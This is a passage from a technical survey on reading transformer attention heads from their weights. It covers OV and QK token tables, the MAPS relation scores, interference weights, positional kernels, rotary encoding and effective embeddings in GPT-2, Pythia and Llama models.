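The identity is exact only if $G$ is a true inverse. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of $W_U$ instead, so their tables are approximate. In GPT-2 that transpose is the embedding matrix itself, which makes their tables the same as the raw-embedding tables. They chose it because people can read only the top of a 50,000-token ranking. To compare candidates for $G$, they took random vectors, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection, and checked how well inner products were preserved. The transpose scored 0.83 and the standard pseudo-inverse 0.10, but the transpose became less accurate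 as they kept more entries.

The team applied this to all the parameters except biases and LayerNorm in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 384 heads. For some hand-picked heads, they printed the 50 largest entries of the output table. One late head pairs the beginnings of surnames with full names, such as "McC" with "McCain". Another pairs prepositions with nouns that complete a phrase, such as "On" with "behalf".

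They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and, at each layer, compared the top 100 tokens of the most active parameter vectors with those of the stream vector. The overlap was larger than with a randomly chosen stream vector. In two BERT models trained from different random seeds, matching parameters by their projections paired each layer with its counterpart, but matching the unprojected parameters gave pairs that looked random.

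These results are good evidence that the weights contain structure related to the vocabulary, but weaker evidence for any particular table. Nobody compared a predicted attention pattern with a real one, and the lists come from hand-picked heads, so they don't show how many heads have no readable pattern.

### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested output tables much more widely. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), covers the OV circuit only. It starts from a relation $R$, such as country to capital, and a set $D_R$ of token pairs that express it, such as France and Paris. For each head, it counts how often the second token $t$ is among the $k$ largest entries in the column of the first token $s$:

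$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k\left(T_{OV}\text{ column of } s\right)\right]$$

A head counts as implementing the relation if the score reaches 15%, which takes seven hits for the 43 country–capital pairs. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more spellings of each word. For copying, $k$ is 1 or 3. Counting hits among the most negative entries in the same way identifies heads that suppress a relation.

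Elhelo and Geva applied this to 20 relations, including first letters of words, antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translations into French and Spanish. They tested GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. To check whether the threshold was too lenient, they ran the procedure on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. No random matrices passed in the other five models.

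Most of these tables use embeddings that have passed through the model's first MLP layer, not raw embeddings. Elhelo and Geva applied this step in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it. They exempted heads in the first attention layer because that layer comes before the MLP. Llama-3.1 70B is therefore the only model in the study whose results are based on raw embeddings for every head.

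To compare the tables with behaviour, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted at the last position. They ran each prompt once with the head's normal attention and once with the head forced to attend only to the last position. The table gives the correlation, across all heads in a model, between the score from the weights and the score from the prompts. Each cell lists the result with forced attention first and with normal attention second.

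| Relation | Llama-3.1 70B (raw embedding) | Llama-3.1 8B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.97 / 0.70 |
| Country to capital | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.88 |
| Copying | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.45 | 0.95 / 0.65 |
| Work to location | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.73 |
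| Word to last letter | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.20 |

The forced condition is the better test of the input model because it differs from the table only in using the real stream vector at the word, which includes everything that earlier layers have added, and the normalisation and biases that go with it. Agreement is high for most relations, including in the 70B model, so a value-side input vector that depends on one token can work well deep into a large model. However, a correlation across heads is a loose standard. It requires the heads to be in roughly the right order, and it would stay high if every table overstated its head's effect by the same factor.

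With normal attention, the results drop most in Pythia and GPT-2 XL, because an output table contains no information about when the head attends to a token. Head 8.11 of GPT-2 Small has a name-copying score of 0.88 based on its weights. It copied 23% of names on the "document about" prompt, but 92% on a prompt that listed repeated names.

The scores also generally worked for words that span several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention condition, the correlation was at most 0.05 below the single-token result.

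Elhelo and Geva then removed the heads that scored highest for a relation, by setting their outputs to zero, and tested the model on questions that needed that relation. In Pythia 12B, removing 75 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing 75 random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks barely changed. The results for Llama-3.1 70B were less clear-cut. Removing 205 heads reduced accuracy on name copying from 99% to 5%, but removing 154 heads for matching nouns to pronouns had no effect. The model may have other ways of doing that task, or those heads may do something else on real text.

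MAPS can also look for functions that nobody has listed in advance. For each head, it finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV circuit lengthens most relative to their original length, collects the top five outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o to describe the pattern. This selection differs almost completely from a list of the largest table entries, which tends to contain tokens with long embeddings. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head in Pythia maps time periods to longer ones, such as week to month and month to year. In 80% of a sample of heads, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. Patterns were common in middle and upper layers (60% to 96% of heads) and rarer in the early and last layers (20% to 60%).

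### A model small enough to check

MAPS does not test the attention table, but Adhikari's models are small enough to examine both tables in full. They have no MLP or LayerNorm, and they solve a simplified indirect object task. Each input consists of a start marker, three names, and an end marker. Two of the names are the same, and the model has to output the one that occurs once. There are six possible names and 60 possible inputs, and the models were trained on all 60 inputs.

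A model with one head gives each of the two names a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads of half the size always predicts the correct name. The first head's output points mostly along the sum of the two name vectors, and the second head's output points mostly along the correct name's vector minus the wrong name's. For example, if the first head adds 2 to both logits, and the second adds 2 to the correct name's logit and subtracts 2 from the other, the totals are 4 for the correct name and 0 for the wrong one.

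The output tables fit this description. The first head's eigenvalues are those of a copying head. Half of the second head's eigenvalues are complex with negative real parts, which is consistent with a head that subtracts as well as copies. The attention tables are less informative. The first head's table has a score of −0.06, as calculated above, which is close to what a random matrix would give. The second head's table has a score of −0.65, mostly because of one eigenvalue of −17.5, so on balance tokens attend away from copies of themselves.

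The two tables don't explain the whole model, because although it has no MLP or normalisation, it does have position vectors, and they matter a great deal. When Adhikari replaced all six name embeddings with their average, the first head's attention pattern stayed the same. This head attends to the positions where the first two names appear, whatever the names are, so its token table explains almost none of its attention.

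Adhikari also retrained the two-head model without position vectors, so the tables describe it exactly. Accuracy fell to about 70%. The order of the names does not affect the answer, so the task does not strictly require position, but the trained solution relies on it heavily.

### Interference

Even when a token table is exact, many of its entries may serve no purpose. A head's output table in GPT-2 Small has a rank of at most 64, so about 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion entries. Training therefore cannot strengthen a useful entry without shifting many others, and if the tokens of a shifted entry never occur together, nothing in the training data corrects the shift.

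In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such entries in a real but very small language model. They define interference weights as interactions through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has an MLP and position vectors but no normalisation. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to produce the same output from a few active units called features, and added the transcoder's error back separately. The whole model then splits into six families of weights, each a product of fixed matrices. In the table, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the transcoder's input and output matrices, and $W_E$ includes a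 column for each of the 1,024 positions.

| Path | Product | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Token to logit | $W_U W_E$ | 21 |
| Token to logit through a head | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | 84 |
| Token to token (attention) | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ | 105 |
| Token to feature | $W_{\text{enc}} W_E$ | 21 |
| Token to feature through a head | $W_{\text{enc}} W_{OV} W_E$ | 84 |
| Feature to logit | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 17 |

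Together these have 331 million weights, over 100 times as many as the original model. With the error term included, they reproduce the original model's output exactly.

The study's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest entry for "IN" in the token-to-logit table is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone reading the entries from largest to smallest would start with one that can only make the model's predictions worse.

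Turner and colleagues use two measures to identify such weights. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output distribution. For a weight $w$ that adds to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source (1 if a token is present, 0 if not, or the attention it receives) and $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

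$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w\,\mathbb{1}_{j \text{ is the next token}}\right]$$

Suppose $w = 2$ and the source is present. If the model gives token $j$ a probability of 0.001 and $j$ is wrong, the effectiveness at that position is 0.002, and removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.0009. The weight is harmful, but so slightly that training does little to remove it. If the probability is 0.3 and $j$ is right, the effectiveness is 0.42, and removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70. The two weights would look identical in a token table because they are the same size.

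The "utions" weight is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights for "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The top of the list then consists of plausible upper-case continuations.

Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are for Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. In another case, the largest inputs to a feature came from position vectors, but position's contribution through attention cancelled them almost exactly, which no single table would have revealed.

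Removing the least effective 70% of weights across the whole model raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with a total loss of about 3.4. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, about 13% had no measurable effect, and roughly 40% were harmful on average, though many of the individual harmful values were too small to distinguish from zero. Summed over the sample, the harm came to 8% of the help. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and in every family the best had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight.

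Pruning left the tables too large to read. The larger cut kept 15% of the weights, which is still about 50 million. Turner and colleagues conclude that tokens and transcoder features are probably the wrong units for a compact description.

Their measures take too much computation to apply throughout a large model, so the amount of interference there is unknown. The pressure that causes it is probably no weaker, since the tiny model has 16 vocabulary tokens for each dimension of its residual stream and GPT-2 Small has about 65. Lists of the largest entries, such as those of Dar and colleagues, are the most vulnerable to interference. MAPS relation scores are less vulnerable because they measure pairs chosen beforehand, and the prompt and removal tests check whether the entries matter when the model runs.

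### Why later layers fit poorly

Beyond the first layer, a raw-embedding table keeps only one term of a longer sum, and sometimes the missing terms determine where a head attends. An induction head attends from the current token to whatever followed that token earlier in the text. It finds that position by matching the current token with the preceding token, which a head in an earlier layer has recorded at each position. The raw-embedding table instead compares the current token with the token at that position, so it doesn't show the match.

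Adhikari measured the effect of this omission in a model with two layers and one head in each. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's input leaves only token and position embeddings. This reduced accuracy by about 100% on the query side, by 93% on the value side, and by 27% on the key side. How well the head works with raw embeddings therefore depends on which of its inputs they replace.

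Deeper models add MLP layers, whose output no fixed matrix can reproduce, and may also erase the token embedding from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this erasure in heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues, which would subtract part of the token's own information. An output table relies on the assumption that a head's output reaches the unembedding unchanged. This is least likely in early layers, which Elhelo and Geva suggest is one reason their method finds fewer patterns there.

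A further difficulty in GPT-2 is that it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so $W_U = W_E^\top$. The direct path becomes $W_E^\top W_E$, whose entry for two tokens is the dot product of their embeddings. Leaving normalisation aside, this matrix is symmetric, so it must promote "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as much as "Obama" after "Barack". Its diagonal holds the squared lengths of the embeddings, so an embedding that stayed in the stream unchanged would push the model to repeat the current token. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so some layer has to counteract this effect.

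This is an inference from the algebra, but it fits Song and Zhong's finding that the residual stream before GPT-2's first layer is nearly orthogonal to the stream after it. Sharing one matrix for embedding and unembedding cannot be the only reason that raw embeddings fit poorly, because the Pythia models have separate matrices and Elhelo and Geva still passed their embeddings through the first MLP.

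Sharing also makes the tables ambiguous. In GPT-2, a stream vector that points along the embedding of "dog" may mean that the current token is "dog" or that the model is about to predict "dog". A late head with a strong diagonal in its attention table may attend to earlier copies of either the current token or the token the model expects next, and the table is the same in both cases.

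## Separating token identity from position and normalisation

A head in GPT-2's first layer reads nothing that an earlier layer wrote, yet a token table still does not describe it exactly, because LayerNorm rescales the token embedding and the position vector together. With the rest of LayerNorm folded into the weights, the key at position $j$ is

$$k_j = W_K\,\frac{e_j + p_j}{\sigma(e_j + p_j)}$$

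plus a constant bias. The numerator splits into a token part and a position part, but the denominator depends on both at once. Suppose a token embedding of length 3 and a position vector of length 4 lie at right angles, so that their sum has length 5. If a token with an embedding of length 4 stands there instead, the sum has length 5.66. The standard deviation grows in proportion, so the position vector now contributes 12% less to the key, although the position is the same.

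### Six exact terms

One response is to keep the denominator and expand everything else. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did this for all 12 heads in GPT-2's first layer. With $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ for the two standard deviations and $b = W_K^\top b_Q$ for the query bias after it has passed through the key matrix, the score before division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ is

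$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

This equation is exact, apart from a constant that softmax cancels. Ke and colleagues plotted the first four terms for BERT. The last two come from the query bias and do not depend on the query's token or position, so they raise or lower a key's score equally for every query, apart from the effect of the mask that hides later positions.

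The token–token term can be used to predict how the model joins word pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", and the early layers have to recombine them, a process called detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues took the second piece of a word, computed the term for it against all 50,257 tokens, and ranked the tokens by score. For "iens", " sap" ranks first in both heads 0.4 and 0.7, and "Al" ranks second in head 0.7, which would give "Aliens". In head 0.7, "Tok" also ranks first for "yo", and " Albert" for " Einstein".

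To go beyond chosen examples, they counted which token pairs occur in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and checked whether each head's scores rank common predecessors highly. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a token that precedes the current one outranks one that does not, so a random ranking scores 0.5. Averaged over current tokens, head 0.7 scored 0.88, head 0.11 scored 0.81, and head 0.6 scored 0.79. Head 0.1 scored only 0.40. Its table has a strong diagonal, so it favours copies of the current token over the first half of a split word.

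To join pieces, the head must also attend to nearby positions, and the two purely positional terms help it do so. The term $b^\top p_j/\sigma_j$ rises almost steadily with $j$, so it is highest for the latest positions a query can attend to. The position–position term oscillates but also favours nearby positions. After softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the last few tokens, and the oscillation almost disappears.

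Kamoda and colleagues then compared this prediction with recorded attention from position 500. It matched for head 0.7 but not for head 0.1, where the position terms alone predict attention mostly to the current position. They attribute the mismatch to the token–token term, which ranges from roughly −50 to 100 in that head, while the position–position term ranges only from about −40 to 0.

They also removed each term in turn and measured the KL divergence between the attention patterns before and after. The token–token term, the two positional terms and the token-only bias term all had large effects. In head 0.7, the bias term correlates with token frequency at −0.68, so rare tokens attract attention whatever the query is. The two mixed terms had smaller effects, so one can plausibly treat token and position separately.

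The scale $\sigma_j$ separately affects the score at the first position. Position vectors have nearly the same variance across the context window, except that it is exceptionally high at the first position and low at the last. Before normalisation, the first position's score is negative. Dividing by a large $\sigma_j$ brings it closer to zero, and so above the more negative scores of other positions. An analysis that drops LayerNorm would miss this effect.

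The terms don't explain how a head avoids joining words that are already whole, since the bias towards nearby tokens applies to those words too. Recent models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no query bias, so they lack two of the six terms.

### The positional kernel

The exact expansion is awkward for predicting attention on a whole text, because every term still contains a scale that depends on both token and position. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, gives up exactness to obtain a key that is a true sum. Fix the attending position $i$. The numerator of the key at position $j$ can be written as $(e_j + p_i) + (p_j - p_i)$, and each bracket then gets its own approximate denominator:

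$$k_j \approx \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_K(e_j + p_i)}{|e_j + p_i|}}_{E_i(t_j)} + \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_K(p_j - p_i)}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + C^2}}}_{P_i(j)}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream, 768, and $C$ is the midpoint of the range of token embedding lengths. The first term depends only on which token is at position $j$, and the second depends only on the position itself.

The content term uses the attending position in place of the token's own position. This introduces little error for nearby tokens, because the length of the sum of a given token vector and its position vector changes slowly along the text. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (2025), a short post, Gibson shows that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. The position term needs a denominator that works for any token, so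 it uses a typical length and Pythagoras' theorem. The theorem applies because token and position vectors are nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.15. But the true length varies by about 20% either way between tokens, which would be a serious error if it multiplied the whole of $p_j$. Subtracting $p_i$ first makes the term small for positions near $i$, and most first-layer heads attend mostly to the previous 50 tokens.

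Because softmax exponentiates the score, the sum becomes a product. Define a content factor for each token and a positional kernel over positions:

$$c(t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top E_i(t)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \kappa_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top P_i(j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The approximate attention pattern is then

$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{\kappa_j\, c(t_j)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_{j'} \kappa_{j'}\, c(t_{j'})$$

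An earlier post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, describes the kernel as the pattern the head would have if every token in the text were identical. Suppose the kernel is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) over three positions and the content factors are 1, 2 and 1. The products are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and their sum $D$ is 1.3, so the attention weights are 15%, 46% and 38%. The middle token gets more attention than the nearest one because its content factor is twice as large.

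Each kernel in GPT-2 Small's first layer decays slowly with distance, covers only nearby positions, or is almost uniform. The kernels depend only weakly on the current token and usually keep their shape when the attending position changes.

Gibson tested the approximate pattern on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, at every attending position. For six heads with slowly decaying kernels, the total variation distance from the true pattern was typically about 0.05, or 5% of the attention. These heads spread their attention widely, so the small distance isn't due to one dominant position. But they were the easiest heads to approximate, because they respond weakly to content and their kernels alone should already be close to the true pattern.

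### Stable denominators and a calibration text

The denominator $D$ has a term for every token in the text, so changing one token changes the attention on all the others. This is the one remaining obstacle to writing the head's output as a simple sum over tokens.

If the kernel is broad, $D$ is an average over many tokens and should vary little. If the tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of $D$ would be the variance of a single content factor times $\sum_j \kappa_j^2$. For a kernel spread evenly over 100 positions, that sum is 0.01, so the standard deviation of $D$ is a tenth of that of a single factor. For a kernel entirely on one position, the sum is 1 and $D$ varies as much as a single factor. Tokens in real text are not independent draws, so this argument only suggests where $D$ might vary little.

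Gibson therefore measured $D$ on 1,000 texts, always with "the" as the current token. Each head's values clustered around a common value, but less tightly for heads 0.0, 0.6 and 0.8. These heads emphasise stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and texts differ in how many they contain. Program code, which has few ordinary sentences, gave outlying values in heads 0.6 and 0.8.

A researcher can then take $D$ from a single ordinary text, the calibration text, and use it for every other text. If a head's true denominator on a new text is 20% higher than the calibrated one, the approximation overstates every token's contribution through that head by 20%, so the tokens' relative contributions stay correct.

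With fixed denominators, the outputs of several heads can go into one formula. Gibson combined heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10 to predict what they jointly add to the input of a neuron in the first MLP layer:

$$\text{contribution} \approx \sum_j \bar\kappa_j\, g(t_j), \qquad g(t) = \sum_h \frac{c^h(t)\; w^\top W_{OV}^h\, \hat x(t)}{D^h\, \sigma_{\text{MLP}}}$$

The vector $w$ holds the neuron's input weights, and $\hat x(t)$ is the normalised sum of the token's embedding and the attending position's vector. This form requires three further simplifications. One median kernel $\bar\kappa$ replaces the six kernels, the values do not depend on the source token's position, and the scale of the LayerNorm before the MLP, $\sigma_{\text{MLP}}$, depends only on the current token and position. Each token in the preceding text then has a fixed score $g(t)$ for the neuron, and nearer tokens get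 more weight.

Because $g$ covers the whole vocabulary, one can infer a neuron's role from its highest and lowest scores. Gibson set the current token to "the", halfway through the context window, and kept neurons whose twentieth-largest score exceeded a threshold. The highest-scoring tokens for neuron 704 include "British", "favour", "Labour", "behaviour" and "programme", and the lowest-scoring include "favor", "color", "program", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It had not been active on the calibration text, so the finding came from the weights rather than the choice of text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or program code, but some selected neurons have only rare, meaningless tokens at the top of their lists.

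To check the formula, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 OpenWebText samples, put "the" at each position in turn, and recorded the six heads' actual contributions. Across the selected neurons, the median correlation between predicted and actual contributions was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. That correlation alone would leave about 10% unexplained. The additional unexplained variance probably reflects errors in level or scale, and the plots show small systematic offsets that Gibson could not account for.

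The formula's errors vary with the denominators. For a neuron that responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual density of stop words. Calibrating on text from the same domain, such as using code to make predictions about code, should reduce such errors, but the researcher then has to know the domain beforehand. The ranking of tokens is more reliable than the predicted magnitudes. The selection favours neurons to which these heads contribute strongly, so the scores provide little evidence about the other neurons in the layer.

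### Running a model on positions or tokens alone

One can also run the model with part of its input removed, rather than rewriting the score. The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does this for a two-layer attention-only model, using random token sequences. Head 0.3 in that model usually attends to the previous token. A query at position 8 attends almost entirely to position 7 when the input contains only position vectors, and almost entirely to the start-of-text marker when it contains only token embeddings. With both, the head divides its attention mainly between those two positions, with about 7% each on positions 6 and 8.

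A second head in the same layer attends two tokens back. When its input contains only positions, it gives 59% of its attention to that token, 28% to the previous token, and about 10% to the token three back. Adding token embeddings spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

The position-only run shows which place each of the two heads prefers, but it exaggerates the preference. Normalisation is a likely cause, since it stretches the position vector to full length when the token embedding is absent. Adding the scores from the two separate runs would therefore not reproduce the combined run's scores, even though the two vectors are summed before normalisation.

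Heads in deeper layers may not use the raw position vectors at all. In GPT-2 Small, the main previous-token heads, which later copying heads rely on, are 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11. Averaging the position embeddings in blocks of ten gives ten neighbouring positions the same vector. A head that located the previous token by comparing raw position vectors would no longer find it, yet the attention patterns of these three heads stay almost the same. The model's output starts to break down only with blocks of about 50 to 100 positions.

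The missing information comes from the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. An early head that spreads its attention evenly averages over one more token at each successive position, so its output carries information about order. This signal can be isolated by feeding the model the same token 1,024 times and subtracting the average stream vector. The remainder at a given layer varies with position and hardly depends on the repeated token. Averaging these processed position signals in blocks of ten just before layer 2 severely damages head 2.2's attention pattern. Head 4.11's pattern mostly survives the same averaging just before layer 4, because the head uses the output of earlier previous-token heads.

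So a position vector taken straight from the embedding matrix is a poor stand-in for a later head's positional input. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, propose a processed version, the effective positional encoding:

$$\text{EPE}_i = \text{MLP}_0(p_i) + p_i$$

This is the position vector plus the first MLP layer's response to that vector alone. They compared it with the change that adding $p_i$ makes to the MLP's output on 300 texts. The median cosine similarity exceeded 0.82 at every position and 0.99 at the first. When they included the first attention layer and normalisation, the median at the first position fell to 0.76.

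Their main test concerned the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to attend to the first position whatever it contains. They changed one component at a time and measured attention from the second half of each text to the first position, excluding the first three layers and the last layer.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
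| Swap the raw position vectors of positions 1 and 2 in the first MLP's output | 0.557 |
| Swap their effective encodings there instead | 0.035 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 from the start | 0.017 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |

The two swaps differ only in which version of the position signal moves, and the sink moves only with the processed version. This is good evidence about the first position, but the same formula can't explain the previous-token heads. It depends only on $p_i$, so after block averaging it would be identical for all ten positions in a block, while those heads still attend to the right one. They need the part of the position signal that comes from early attention.

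### Rotary encoding

Some models add positional information to the attention scores instead of the residual stream. T5 learns a bias for each distance between query and key, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. Gibson notes that both are easier to handle than GPT-2, because the softmax of these biases is already the positional kernel and LayerNorm needs no approximation.

Most current open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is harder. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating both vectors leaves only the difference between their positions in the score:

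$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The matrix $R_{j-i}$ rotates pair $f$ by $(j-i)\,\omega_f$, where $\omega_f = 10000^{-2f/d_{\text{head}}}$ in the standard version. The first pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per position, and the last by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

Rotary position embeddings remove GPT-2's problem in the first layer, because the stream there holds only the token embedding. But a single token table no longer gives the attention score, because the combined query–key matrix is different for each distance between tokens, as *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) explains. Moving the rotations into the two input vectors keeps the matrix fixed, but makes those inputs depend on position again.

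The attention score also does not split into a content factor and a distance factor, as it does in the kernel formula. Suppose a head uses only the fastest pair, and its query points the same way as the key of token A and the opposite way from the key of token B. At a distance of 6, A scores $\cos 6 = 0.96$ and B scores −0.96. At a distance of 3, A scores −0.99 and B scores 0.99, so the ranking of the two tokens reverses. Gibson warns that a head could in principle do one job at some distances and another at others, and could not rule this out after a preliminary look at the Pythia models. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the formula, where the size and starting angle of every rotating component depend on content.

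Whether this matters depends on the head, and the weights give some indication. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits the matrix into the part at distance zero and the change that rotation causes:

$$W_Q^\top R_{\Delta} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K + W_Q^\top (R_{\Delta} - I)\, W_K$$

The measure $\rho$ is the squared size of the second part divided by that of the first, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on. If $\rho$ is zero, the score does not depend on any of those distances, and one fixed matrix describes the head. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, $\rho$ correlated at −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly a head behaved as an induction head. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads fell within the lowest 7% to 30% of $\rho$ values. A high $\rho$ shows only that position could affect the head,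 because the stream vectors it reads may not lie along the directions that rotation changes.

At the other extreme, some heads hardly depend on content. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) studies heads that attend at a fixed distance, including previous-token heads, in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. Before rotation, the queries and keys of these heads point in almost the same direction for every token, so the rotations produce nearly all the variation in the score. The heads also attend this way on random prompts.

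For such heads one can replace every query and key with its average. *TriAttention* (2026), a method for reducing the memory that long texts require, uses this to write the score as a function of the distance $\Delta$ alone:

$$\hat s(\Delta) = \sum_f |\bar q_f|\,|\bar k_f|\cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f)$$

The averages $\bar q_f$ and $\bar k_f$ come from sample texts, and $\phi_f$ is the angle between them. This is the nearest rotary equivalent of the positional kernel, although it needs activations as well as weights. Its mean correlation with the real scores was above 0.5 across all heads in each of three models. For the first head of the first layer in Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.72, which corresponds to about half of the variance. Distance alone is therefore a useful input model for many rotary heads, but it leaves much of the variance in their scores unexplained.

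Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define this contrast precisely in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally on a text if shuffling the earlier key vectors leaves the score at each place unchanged, and symbolically if each score moves with its key vector. They prove that a head can come close to doing both only if its scores over the earlier tokens are nearly equal. In the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, symbolic behaviour is associated with slow rotations and positional behaviour with moderately fast ones. A head's behaviour can differ between texts, so a result on one text does not establish which input model suits it in general.

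Beyond the first layer, rotary encoding does not keep position entirely out of the residual stream. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, fitted attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with one free parameter for each distance, then added the absolute positions of query and key. In the most affected heads, adding absolute positions explained a further 5% of the variance in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral.

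Ruscio and colleagues trace the effect to two sources. Under the causal mask, the softmax denominator has more terms at later positions, whatever the scores are. The first position can also attend only to itself, so its residual stream vector depends on its own token alone, and later heads pass this signal on. Assuming the two sources add up, they attribute 49% to 80% of the effect among the first five query positions to the mask and the rest to the residual stream. The effect is small beyond about 25 tokens. Near the start of a text, the input to a later head can therefore contain traces of absolute position that an input model built only from tokens would omit.

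## Adding the first MLP layer: the effective embedding

In GPT-2, every head after the first layer reads a residual stream that contains the first MLP layer's output. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so if the earlier attention heads add no information from other positions, its output depends only on the current token. Researchers can then compute this output for every token in the vocabulary and use it in place of the raw embedding as input to a head's QK or OV circuit. They call this vector the effective embedding.

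### From task circuits to a definition

The idea came out of studies of single tasks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small picks the correct name from two in the indirect object task, and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Three of these heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name movers, write the answer. On average, these three give 59% of their attention to the correct name.

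To check that the name movers copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP layer. They passed it through the head's OV circuit, as if the head attended to nothing else, and converted the result to logits. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the correct name's logit, so the team reversed the sign of the OV matrix for these heads. With the sign reversed, the two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

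For heads 9.6 and 9.9, this test leaves out everything that layers 1 to 8 wrote, so copying a name needs little from the middle of the network. But the test vector depends on more than the name token, because it comes from real sentences and includes the position vector and whatever the first-layer heads added. The names also came from a list of 100 English first names, a narrow class of words.

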